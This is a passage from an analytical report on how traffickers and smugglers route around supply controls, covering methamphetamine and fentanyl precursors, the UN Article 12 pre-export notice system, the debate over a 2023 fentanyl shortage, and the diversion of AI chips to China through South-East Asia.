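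Some controls failed because they covered chemicals that drug makers were not using, or because they affected only small laboratories. In several cases supply came from another country. After the Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009, arrests and overdoses involving methamphetamine did not fall, and the researchers suggest that organised groups bought the medicines used to make it in neighbouring countries that had not tightened theirs. After Canada's rules of 2003 and 2004, the purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose, and Giommoni and colleagues attribute this to Mexican producers replacing the lost supply.

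Controls on methamphetamine precursors typically worked for four months to two years. Controls on chemicals for heroin and cocaine worked for longer, in one cocaine case for at least seven years. Giommoni and colleagues think this is because methamphetamine makers can relocate and change ingredients more easily than heroin and cocaine producers. The cocaine result is so large that they want researchers to check it in other countries. If a chemical control really made cocaine scarce at its source, cocaine should also have become scarce in Europe and Australia.

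Much of the evidence comes from James Cunningham's group, which wrote the twelve studies that Giommoni had reviewed separately in 2024. Seven of the 26 studies had a high risk that some other event influenced the outcome. None of the studies examined in depth how strictly the authorities enforced the rules, which is the most important question for countries that adopt a control only on paper. The newest intervention in the review dates from 2010, before most of the current trade in substitute chemicals.

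### Article 12 and advance notice of exports

Article 12 of the 1988 UN drug convention sets the international rules. It requires each party to take the measures it deems appropriate to prevent diversion, which leaves a lot of room for weak ones. The controls now cover 51 chemicals, listed in Tables I and II, and the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs can add more. Each year, governments must also report their seizures and what they know of diversion methods to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent 13-member body in Vienna.

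Pre-export notices address displacement more directly than any other part of the system. A government can formally ask exporting countries to notify it before any shipment of listed chemicals leaves for its territory. They then have to tell it what is coming, how much and for whom. Officials in the importing country check whether the company exists, has a licence and actually ordered the goods. If something is wrong they object, and the exporting country can hold the shipment. Since 2006 governments have done this through an INCB website called PEN Online.

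The system does stop shipments. In March 2025 a notice prevented the diversion of three tons of a fentanyl precursor that had come under international control only three months earlier. *UN drug alert stops shipment* (Mishra, 2026) reports that this amount could have made between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl. Governments monitored over 34,000 planned shipments through the website in 2025.

Membership is nearly complete. INCB's *Precursors* (2025) lists 191 states and the European Union as parties. The six states outside are Equatorial Guinea, Kiribati, Papua New Guinea, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Tuvalu. None of them is a major producer of ephedrine, and the countries in this section's story, including India and China, all belong. Actual participation is a good deal lower:

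| Step | Governments |
|---|---|
| Joined the convention | 191 |
| Had access to the notice website | 169 |
| Used it regularly | 145 |
| Formally asked to receive notices | 122 |
| Sent the annual report for 2023 by November 2024 | 115 |
| Described methods of diversion in that report | 33 |

Traffickers can plan around these gaps. Under Article 12, an exporting country has no duty to notify a government that has not asked for notices. Mexican traffickers routed ephedrine through Central Africa in 2008, and much of the region, including Cameroon, Chad and Gabon, had still not asked for notices by late 2024. None of those three countries had sent INCB a report for 2023. Thirteen countries had not told INCB which of their authorities, if any, was fully responsible for precursors, so a notice sent to one of them may reach nobody.

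Officials do not always read the notices they receive. According to INCB figures from July 2025, recipients had viewed 85 per cent of the about 500,000 notices sent since 2006, leaving some 75,000 unopened. Officials who do open a notice may also have poor information to judge it by. More than 45 countries and territories had gone over ten years without updating their estimates of how much ephedrine and similar chemicals they legitimately need. In some countries the estimates far exceeded actual imports, which makes an oversized order look normal.

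Another weakness is that the lists omit most of the chemicals involved. Of the 147 chemicals that governments reported in incidents over the year to November 2024, only 18 were under international control. A government that fully enforces the convention still has no treaty duty to stop the other 129. About 50 countries control some unlisted chemicals on their own. A voluntary version of the notice website covers unlisted chemicals, but only 42 governments were using it. The Commission votes on chemicals after traffickers have switched to them, and INCB itself has called the Article 12 system reactive.

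Traffickers could therefore still choose among countries to supply them, despite near-universal membership. In the leakage formula, real coverage was much lower than one would expect from 191 parties, and the uncovered share could grow quickly because a transit country needs only a port and a company with a plausible name to start supplying Mexico. The notice system probably made diversion from the large lawful exporters harder, but no study in the 2025 review tested that, so its separate effect is unknown.

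### Back to ephedrine

UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, part of its World Drug Report 2026, reports that producers relied increasingly on the chemicals for the newer production method from 2014 to 2021. Some of these chemicals then came under international control, and after 2022 traffickers in some countries seem to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. The two made up about two thirds of all methamphetamine precursors that authorities seized in 2024, so traffickers could evidently still get them after 35 years of government controls.

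The return is partial, as producers in Mexico and Europe still use the newer method. European production for export takes place mainly in the Netherlands and Belgium. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine are most common in East and South-East Asia and in Africa. Producers in Afghanistan relied heavily on a local wild plant that contains ephedrine, but UNODC sees signs that they too are moving to the manufactured chemicals. European authorities often trace their precursors to China, according to *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026) from the EU's drugs agency, EUDA.

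Worldwide seizures of finished methamphetamine tripled between 2014 and 2024, while seizures of its precursors fell by 85 per cent and the number of dismantled laboratories fell by 94 per cent. UNODC attributes this to larger laboratories, relocation to countries with weaker controls, and a narrower definition of what counts as a laboratory. Because the two-thirds share is of a much smaller total, one or two large seizures could change it. INCB recorded seizures of over 15 tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2023, more than in the previous two years together. Authorities also seized almost 56 tons of a single family of substitute chemicals that year, though some of this would have gone into amphetamine, a related drug.

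Pakistan reported the largest seizures of raw ephedrine in 2023, over 5 tons in 21 cases, and INCB thinks this may point to a new route from West Asia to Europe. The Board also reported the suspected diversion of a ton of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine that a European exporter had planned to send to Africa. Mexican production methods have appeared in South Asia and Southern Africa, allegedly with the help of Mexican trafficking organisations. In 2024, 60 countries and territories took part in a joint operation run by INCB against the diversion of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine.

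*Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), by NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, found that the total volume of precursor shipments to Mexico had been broadly stable since 2020, while the routes, intermediary countries and companies involved had changed dramatically. The paper is mainly about fentanyl, but customs officers looking for methamphetamine precursors face the same difficulty, because the total can stay steady even when the suppliers change completely.

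The largest growth is in Asia. UNODC (2026) reports that authorities in East and South-East Asia seized 349 tons of methamphetamine in 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2024 and over five times as much as a decade earlier. Better policing could account for some of that increase, but probably not most of it.

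## Fentanyl precursors after China's 2019 control of the whole drug class

A fentanyl producer needs so little raw material that shipping it by an indirect route costs almost nothing. According to the U.S. Treasury's April 2026 press release *Treasury Sanctions Global Illicit Drug Supply Chain Supporting the Sinaloa Cartel*, one kilogram of a common precursor yields around 1.83 kilograms of fentanyl, enough for about 900,000 lethal doses. A detour through another country that added $1,000 to the price of each kilogram of precursor would cost the producer about a tenth of a cent more per lethal dose. A longer route would cost methamphetamine makers more, because they buy ephedrine by the ton.

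### Finished fentanyl from China

Illicit fentanyl began to spread through the American drug market around 2014. Officers at US border crossings seized 1 kg of it in 2013 and 675 kg in 2017, according to *The opioid mortality epidemic in North America*. Mexican groups already sold the drug, but the purest fentanyl came from Chinese sellers who shipped it directly to American buyers. The DEA traced to China 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl seized from shipments to the United States in 2016 and 2017.

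That figure leaves out diluted powder, so it overstates China's share of the whole market. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* reports that seizures of fentanyl shipped directly from China totaled just over 116 kg in 2017. If both totals cover the same border, direct shipments from China made up about a sixth of the weight seized. They may still have contained most of the actual fentanyl because they were much purer.

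Until 2019, Chinese law listed fentanyl's chemical relatives one at a time, so a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and sell a variant that was not on the list. By April 2026 the INCB knew of 183 such variants with no legitimate use, and UNODC thinks laboratories could make thousands. On 1 April 2019, after pressure from the first Trump administration, three Chinese authorities announced class-wide scheduling, which legally controls a whole family of related drugs at once, including variants nobody has made yet. The rule defined the family by its chemical structure and took effect on 1 May.

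Direct shipments of fentanyl from China almost disappeared. Seizures of these shipments came to less than 200 grams in 2019, and the US State Department reported in 2025 that officers had detected almost none since the control. The evidence that this route closed is strong, but the evidence that the new rule alone closed it is a little weaker, because the 2019 total includes the four months before the rule took effect. Part of the drop must have come earlier, perhaps because sellers expected the ban.

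### Precursors for laboratories in Mexico

The 2019 control covered the drug but not most of its ingredients. In *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, describes how the Chinese part of the trade then moved towards precursors, online brokers and money laundering. Chinese law listed only two fentanyl precursors until September 2024, so for more than five years a company that could no longer export the drug could still lawfully sell many of the chemicals for making it.

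Unlicensed fentanyl production is a crime in Mexico too, but criminal groups there could still run laboratories and receive chemicals. Manufacture moved to Mexico, which took part in drug controls on paper, while the precursors kept coming from China, which had controlled only the finished product.

Seizures, arrests and the State Department's reporting provide good evidence that Mexico now makes most of the fentanyl for the American market. US Customs and Border Protection seized about 5.1 tons of fentanyl in the 2021 fiscal year and 12.3 tons in 2023. It is less certain that the 2019 control caused production to shift there from China. DEA's *Fentanyl Flow to the United States* named Mexico as a primary source, alongside China, when it described the trade in 2019. Mexican production would probably have grown anyway, and the loss of the Chinese drug left more of the market to Mexican producers.

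In March 2026, US intelligence agencies named China and India as the primary source countries for fentanyl precursors and pill-pressing equipment. Much of the public evidence on individual Chinese companies consists of indictments, which are accusations, and sanctions, which are administrative decisions. For example, the US Treasury said in 2025 that CIBanco, a Mexican bank, had processed more than $2.1 million between 2021 and 2024 for Mexican companies paying Chinese precursor suppliers. Treasury did not publish the full evidence. The State Department says it has no evidence that the Chinese government deliberately directs drug shipments to the United States.

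China's licensed fentanyl industry is too small to matter much here. According to Chinese government figures, which nobody has independently verified, it made about 85 kg of the raw drug in 2023 and exported none to North America.

### Controlling the precursors one by one

UN member states had listed seven fentanyl precursors by May 2026. China finished adopting the UN list in mid-2025, then began restricting exports of other chemicals depending on the destination country.

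| In force | Chinese control | Exports it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | All fentanyl-related drugs, as a class | All destinations |
| September 2024 | Seven chemicals, including three fentanyl precursors | All destinations |
| July 2025 | Two more fentanyl precursors | All destinations |
| November 2025 | Export licences for 13 chemicals | United States, Canada, Mexico |
| May 2026 | Export licences for three more, 16 in all | United States, Canada, Mexico |

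When precursors are listed by name, producers can switch to a chemical that is not yet on the list, a problem that class-wide scheduling solved for the drug itself. China has since used class-wide controls against nitazenes and orphines, two other families of synthetic opioids. Doing the same with precursors would be much harder. A ban on fentanyl variants with no legitimate use barely affects lawful firms, but the industries that make precursors also supply medicines, pesticides, plastics and textiles, and a ban on a whole chemical family could stop much of that trade.

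Listing does seem to change the behaviour of some sellers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the DEA believes that Chinese companies may have become reluctant to export controlled precursors and that many producers in Mexico may be struggling to get key ingredients. In November 2024 American prosecutors announced charges against Hubei Aoks, a Chinese chemical company, and said China's Ministry of Public Security had told them that it had made arrests and that the company had been dissolved. Liu warns against generalising from that case. She judges a control by whether it leads to refused licences, seizures, prosecutions and closed firms, and China has published little about any of these.

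### Licences for three destinations

The November 2025 rule is Announcement No. 73 of China's Ministry of Commerce, according to ChemRadar's *Catalogue of Precursor Chemicals Exported to Particular Countries (Regions) (2025)*. Five agencies issued it jointly on 10 November, and it took effect the same day. It revised the lists of chemicals and countries under an existing regulation. The agencies put 13 chemicals on the revised chemical list and added the United States, Mexico and Canada to the country list, so exporters now need a licence to send any of the 13 to those three countries. WorldECR's *China enacts restrictions on precursor chemicals to US following Trump-Xi deal* (2025) adds that exports to other countries do not require a licence.

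Suppose a trading company in Wuhan receives two orders for the same chemical, one from Mexico City and one from Guatemala City. It has to apply for a licence for the Mexican order, and an official can ask who the buyer is. The Guatemalan order needs no licence, so nobody has to ask, and the goods can then cross Guatemala's land border into Mexico. The rule works only if the first destination on the paperwork is also the final one, and a smuggler would misstate that. In Reuter's terms, the rule raises the cost of the direct route but not of the detour.

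Limiting the rule to three countries spares lawful customers in Asia, Europe and elsewhere from paperwork and lets officials concentrate on the orders most likely to end in fentanyl. The rule also stops exporters who were selling directly to Mexico out of carelessness and would not bother to sell through a third country. Chinese authorities have tried to make firms more careful in general by publishing warnings about other chemicals, including a notice on eight of them in May 2026.

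The White House had announced broader controls. After the American and Chinese presidents met in October 2025, it reported that China would stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and would "strictly control exports of certain other chemicals to all destinations in the world". If China required a licence to export the 13 chemicals to any country, exporters could no longer avoid the requirement by naming a third country as the destination, although a false buyer there might still fool the licensing office.

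### The bargain behind the Chinese controls

Beijing has tended to act on fentanyl when it was part of a wider negotiation with Washington. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume cooperation against drugs when they met in San Francisco in November 2023. Within days, China's narcotics commission warned companies about selling chemicals that customers could turn into drugs. A joint working group first met in January 2024, and the September 2024 listings followed. China says the two sides have exchanged information more than a hundred times since then, but American officials have not published enough to show what the exchanges achieved.

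In February 2025 the second Trump administration put an extra 10 per cent duty on Chinese goods, citing China's failure to stop precursor suppliers, and it soon doubled the rate. China replied that the tariffs had "dealt a heavy blow" to cooperation. After the October summit China introduced its licences and the United States cut the fentanyl duty back to 10 per cent.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs imposed under the president's emergency powers, including the fentanyl tariff. China nevertheless extended its export controls around the presidents' meetings in May and September 2026, and before the September meeting it issued new rules on how courts should handle fentanyl cases. So the tariff cannot be the only reason for Chinese cooperation. Beijing may have wanted other trade concessions or a successful summit.

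Liu thinks Biden's channels were better for steady technical work and Trump's pressure was better for making fentanyl a priority, but that neither produced enforcement that outsiders can measure. A control that depends on good relations may weaken when relations worsen. The United States also cut back some of its own work, closing the DEA's offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2024 and temporarily stopping programmes in Mexico against precursors and laboratories when it froze foreign aid in 2025.

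### From Surat to Guatemala

The best-documented example of the detour through Guatemala starts in India and predates the Chinese licences. The DEA had described India in 2019 as an emerging source of finished fentanyl powder and precursors. Several of the later cases involve Surat, an industrial city in the state of Gujarat.

Only one of these cases has led to a conviction. The founder of Raxuter Chemicals, a Surat company, pleaded guilty in New York in April 2026 to smuggling and distributing more than 50 pounds (23 kg) of fentanyl precursors. The IRS's *Executive of Indian chemical company pleads guilty* (2026) calls this the first felony conviction of an India-based supplier of these chemicals. He received a 54-month sentence. Prosecutors said he had supplied buyers in the United States and Mexico, but roughly 20 kg of the total seems to have gone to New York in one shipment he had arranged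 with an undercover officer, according to The Indian Express' *Fentanyl labelled Vitamin C, antacids*. The case proves that a Surat exporter was willing to sell, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the city was sending.

The allegations in the larger case are still unproven. Gujarat's Anti-Terrorist Squad arrested a Surat chemicals supplier and a saleswoman in March 2025. A court framed charges that October, and both are out on bail awaiting trial. The US Treasury also sanctioned them in April 2026, which does not require a conviction.

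Police accuse the pair of using forged end-use certificates, which are signed statements of who will use an exported good and for what, to buy precursors from registered Indian manufacturers. According to The Indian Express' *Two Indians, their firms hit by US sanctions for fentanyl 'dealings'*, the stated purposes were anaesthetics in some cases and herbicides and pesticides in others. The pair then allegedly sent the chemicals by air under false labels to J and C Import, a business in Guatemala City, to be taken overland to Mexico. Police suspect that the business was a front for the Sinaloa Cartel, one of Mexico's largest trafficking organisations. Treasury says that the business's operator received 116 kg of a single precursor over two months. By the yield estimate in the same press release, that would make about 212 kg of fentanyl, two and a half times what China's licensed manufacturers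 reported making in all of 2023.

Official accounts do not quite agree on which chemicals were involved. ThePrint's *US hails India's role in disrupting fentanyl supply chain* (2026) reports that police believe the pair obtained more than 130 kg from a Hyderabad company in 2024, and names two substances that India already restricted. If those were the chemicals, someone used false papers to get past an existing control. Treasury names a different precursor, which India added to its list of export-controlled chemicals only on 23 January 2025, according to Legality Simplified's *Ministry of Finance Announces Amendments to NDPS Regulations*. If Treasury is right, the 2024 consignments contained a chemical that was not yet on the list. Both accounts could be correct if they describe different consignments.

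Each company or official along such a route sees only part of it. The manufacturer sees a certificate, the airline sees a label, and customs officers in Guatemala see an import from a pharmaceutical supplier. None of them can easily learn what happens at the Mexican border. In The Indian Express' *Gujarat: Narcotics Control Bureau launches code of conduct*, the president of the Gujarat Chemical Association said that customers may buy through brokers and that papers can look complete while the real use stays unclear. Deccan Herald reports that the arrests followed nearly four months of phone tapping, so the certificates do not seem to have exposed the scheme.

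India has adopted controls of its own, and was six months ahead of China in restricting the precursor that Treasury names. It regulated seven fentanyl precursors by January 2026, but that month the Central Bureau of Narcotics still warned traders, in its *Trade advisory* (2026), of growing concern about diversion. In June 2026 the Narcotics Control Bureau launched a code of conduct for the chemical industry, but it is voluntary.

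Nobody has published a reliable estimate of India's share of the precursor trade, and prosecutions cannot supply one because they also reflect where the police were looking. The Surat cases show that a second large chemical industry could supply the same Mexican buyers, but not that it replaced what Chinese companies stopped selling.

### A shortage of fentanyl in 2023?

American deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone, mostly fentanyl, fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 37,393, less than half the peak of 77,695 in the twelve months to June 2023. The decline is some evidence that Mexican producers could not replace every lost supplier, since controls on precursors should otherwise have made little difference to American users.

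In January 2026 Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and four colleagues proposed an explanation in the Policy Forum section of *Science*. They argued that the illicit fentanyl trade had suffered a sudden loss of supply from about the middle of 2023, possibly because of Chinese action against precursors. Their evidence combined death records, data on purity and seizures, and reports of shortages, some of them from social media. DEA figures for powder purity fell from about 25 per cent in 2023 to 11 per cent by the end of 2024. Deaths and supply fell similarly in Canada, which had very different drug policies, so one co-author, Jonathan Caulkins, thinks the two countries probably share a cause. The argument has persuaded some sceptics of drug enforcement to take supply seriously. A writer at the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, called the paper excellent and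 added a temporary shortage to an earlier list of likely causes.

The dates weaken the case for a link to China. No Chinese measure in the table above took effect between May 2019 and September 2024, and the two governments did not resume cooperation until November 2023. The November 2025 licences came long after the fall began. Chinese companies may have grown more cautious once American prosecutors started to charge them, as they did with three firms in June 2023, or Chinese police may have acted without announcing it. Either could explain a shortage in 2023, but enforcement would then have mattered more than the published lists.

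Vangelov's group compared national fentanyl purity with national deaths from January 2019 to October 2024 and found a correlation of 0.37, where 1 means that two measures move together perfectly. In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) tested this evidence by comparing the same purity figures with deaths in each of four US regions. They removed the part of each series that its own past could predict, then checked whether unexpected changes in purity coincided with unexpected changes in deaths.

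Deaths did not consistently rise and fall with purity, as they would be expected to if purity drove them. Between July 2022 and September 2023 purity rose from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent, but monthly death rates fell by 45 per cent in the Midwest, 20 per cent in the Northeast and 15 per cent in the South. They rose only in the West, by 9 per cent. When purity fell over the following year, deaths fell by 44 to 49 per cent in all four regions. In that second period, the statistical link between purity and deaths was significant in the Northeast and Midwest but not in the South or West.

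As a further check, they compared deaths with two economic measures that cannot affect an overdose. Before adjustment, deaths had a correlation of 0.63 with inflation and −0.73 with consumer confidence, both stronger than the 0.37 correlation with purity. Many things rose and fell together in the years after the pandemic, so a correlation between any two of them is weak evidence that one caused the other.

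The purity figures may also exaggerate the drop. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA directed its laboratories towards seizures of 800 grams or more, which are usually purer than what dealers sell on the street. Samples from its regular field laboratories in 2023 averaged 19.7 per cent, while those from a smaller programme that selected larger seizures averaged 33.5 per cent. Mixing more wholesale samples into the series would raise the 2023 figure, so part of the later fall could reflect a change in sampling.

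The reanalysis has only 12 or 15 monthly observations in each period, too few to rule out a moderate effect. It tests only purity, whereas Vangelov's group also relied on reported shortages, seizures and the Canadian parallel. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that purity may have fallen in some places and that drug supply affects deaths, but they reject the claim that one national shortage is enough to explain the decline in deaths.

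### Slow displacement, or other causes

If the shortage was real, displacement was slow and incomplete. The precursor is essential and makes up so little of the drug's cost that demand for it is very inelastic, which makes leakage high. Its price therefore cannot have been the obstacle. A shortage would mean that producers could not find enough of the chemical at almost any price, because suppliers outside the controls needed time to expand or because Mexican buyers did not yet know and trust them.

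Methamphetamine offers some support for this, since its makers needed about 18 months to recover from the loss of two suppliers in 1995. But controls on methamphetamine precursors rarely worked for longer than two years, and fentanyl deaths were still falling two and a half years after their peak. The length of the decline surprised Vangelov's co-authors too, and Maryland Today's *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* (2026) notes that it had already lasted longer than experts expected, even though producers could still get other chemicals. China's very large share of world chemical trade might make its suppliers harder to replace than those two American companies.

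Deaths could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to precursors. Dasgupta and colleagues mention wider distribution of naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses, along with better access to treatment and a move from injecting to smoking. Fewer people are starting to use opioids, and existing users are ageing. Dealers in some places have mixed fentanyl with sedatives, and some users respond by taking less. Deaths from stimulants and other non-opioid drugs have fallen as well, which a fentanyl shortage would not directly explain. If such causes account for the whole decline, Mexican producers may have replaced every lost supplier, and the death figures can't be used to judge how well the controls worked.

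The timing across the country offers some evidence for each account. Deaths in some states peaked as early as 2021, well before the supposed shortage, so something else must have started the decline there. From October 2023, deaths fell nearly equally in all four regions, which fits a cause that affected the whole country at once. A shortage of precursors is one candidate among several. Liu judges a Chinese contribution plausible but not proven, and the dates of the Chinese measures are another reason for caution.

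Town-by-town tests of the drugs people buy would help distinguish between the two accounts. British Columbia has some of these tests because local services there check drugs for users. A study of those samples found that deaths rose with fentanyl concentration on average, but concentration explained more than half of the variation in deaths in some districts and none in others.

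## AI chips reaching Chinese users through third countries

Since October 2022 the United States has barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, without a licence. It tightened the rule in October 2023 and extended it to a weaker chip for a few months in 2025. In December 2025 it announced that it would allow some sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip.

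Chinese companies have kept acquiring computing power despite the controls. Some buy smuggled chips, some rent chips in other countries, and many use chips made in China. Analysts measure the total in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, and the newer B200 counts as about two and a half H100s.

### Singapore, Malaysia and other stops on the way

Small shipments leave traces in public records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and South-East Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through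 Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, so it is sure the true volume is higher.

Customs totals suggest that the real figure is much higher than the one C4ADS found. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is more than 200 times what C4ADS found on all three routes. Customs offices can disagree for innocent reasons, such as how they record goods that only pass through a port, and Epoch AI claims only that the gap is consistent with smuggling.

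Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. Malaysia was building its own data centres at the time, so the increase doesn't show how many of the machines went on to China.

About 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue came from customers with a billing address in Singapore, but only 1 to 2 per cent came from goods shipped there, according to Fortune. This is not suspicious in itself, because many companies pay through a regional office, but it means that most servers billed to Singapore never pass through its customs. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the final users in transactions worth about $390 million.

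### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far became public in New York in March 2026. Federal prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, outside broker Ting-Wei Sun, and a sales manager in Taiwan. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, each was charged with conspiring to violate export control law, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiring to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States.

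Prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that most of its orders went on to China in unmarked boxes. The only specific figure they give for servers sent to China is at least $510 million, over a few weeks in April and May 2025. Later reports place the company in Thailand and name the Chinese technology group Alibaba as the recipient, which Alibaba denies.

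Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for 2 November 2026. The sales manager is a fugitive. The charges against Liaw and the sales manager remain allegations. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which denies knowing of the scheme. Taiwan has separately indicted nine people over shipments of another Nvidia chip, the B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

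Other cases are much smaller. In the first American conviction for diverting AI chips, a Houston-area man admitted a scheme to send $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China and Hong Kong. He received more than $50 million from companies and individuals that prosecutors tied to China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney as saying that officers stopped about $100 million worth from leaving. The reported value of a smuggling scheme can therefore be well above the value of the chips that arrived.

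In a separate case in March 2026, American authorities arrested three people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. They had allegedly signed false statements that the equipment was not meant for China (Kozlowskyj, 2026, *AI Chip Smuggling*). The Surat fentanyl case also involved similar forged assurances. By November 2026, the United States had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

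Tighter rules may have increased smuggling. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips in the next three months. The $510 million in the Super Micro indictment dates from the same spring. But the B200 began to reach smugglers that April too, and Chinese buyers would have wanted it even if they could still get the H20.

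### How many chips, and what share of China's computing power

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS ran many simulations of two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, buy in bulk from server builders and send part of each order to China. CNAS took the order sizes from press reports where it could find them.

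As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise openly because selling such chips is not illegal in China, which has no reason to help enforce controls aimed at it.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed estimate, and it works from both ends of the trade. At the export end, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and investigative journalism, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that journalists and investigators had found about a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. The result was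 about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI also estimated the number from the Chinese end. It multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added chips that bypass dealers, which gave about 700,000. Combining this with the other estimate gave 660,000.

| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
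| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected its estimate forward from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for counting dealers. Much of the difference between the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates comes from Epoch AI's assumption that smugglers moved more of the newest chips in 2025.

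Two cases make up nine tenths of Epoch AI's documented total. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for about 111,000. If Megaspeed's missing chips never went to China, the total would fall by about 40 per cent. Epoch AI's simulation allows for that possibility.

Its median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would make smuggled chips about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. With the same figures for legal and Chinese-made chips, the share would be about a fifth at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end. CNAS gives a much lower share for 2024, with a median of 10 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired that year (range 1 to 40) and 6 per cent of the capacity for running finished models (range 1 to 30). Smuggling probably grew between the two dates, but the two studies also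 calculate shares of different totals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would make the median share less than a quarter.

These figures cannot be turned into a leakage rate, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. If they would have bought two million more H100-equivalents, smuggling replaced a third of the loss. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including what China makes itself. The gap remains wide despite large-scale smuggling, though some of it would exist without the controls because American companies spend so much more.

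### Renting in Malaysia, and the Megaspeed affair

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without bringing them to China. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia has since required permits to export American AI chips, but the permits do not affect chips that stay in the country.

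Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of chip smuggling leaves out rented chips, because renting was generally lawful under American rules at the time, as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not use the chips for a forbidden purpose. ChinaTalk counts rented chips and thinks that they and domestic chips together make up most of China's supply.

Megaspeed is suspected of both renting and smuggling AI chips. It began as the foreign arm of a Chinese video game developer and took its present name in March 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). All its shares went to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company that bears the Chinese name of Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who ran Megaspeed. By November 2023, the shares belonged to an entity owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman. Megaspeed then imported at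 least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware in under three years, and Bloomberg and The New York Times describe it as the largest importer of Nvidia equipment in South-East Asia.

The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese summary of a New York Times investigation, reports suspicions that these centres served customers in China remotely. Serving them remotely would not necessarily have been illegal, but it could have been if Megaspeed had shipped the chips on a Chinese company's behalf. According to the investigation, most of the chips came through the American branch of a Chinese company that Washington had penalised for supplying China's military.

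Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling mainly because it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or some may have been in storage or at places Nvidia did not inspect. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's facilities and found no evidence of shipments to China. Megaspeed calls its business "legitimate and lawful" and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

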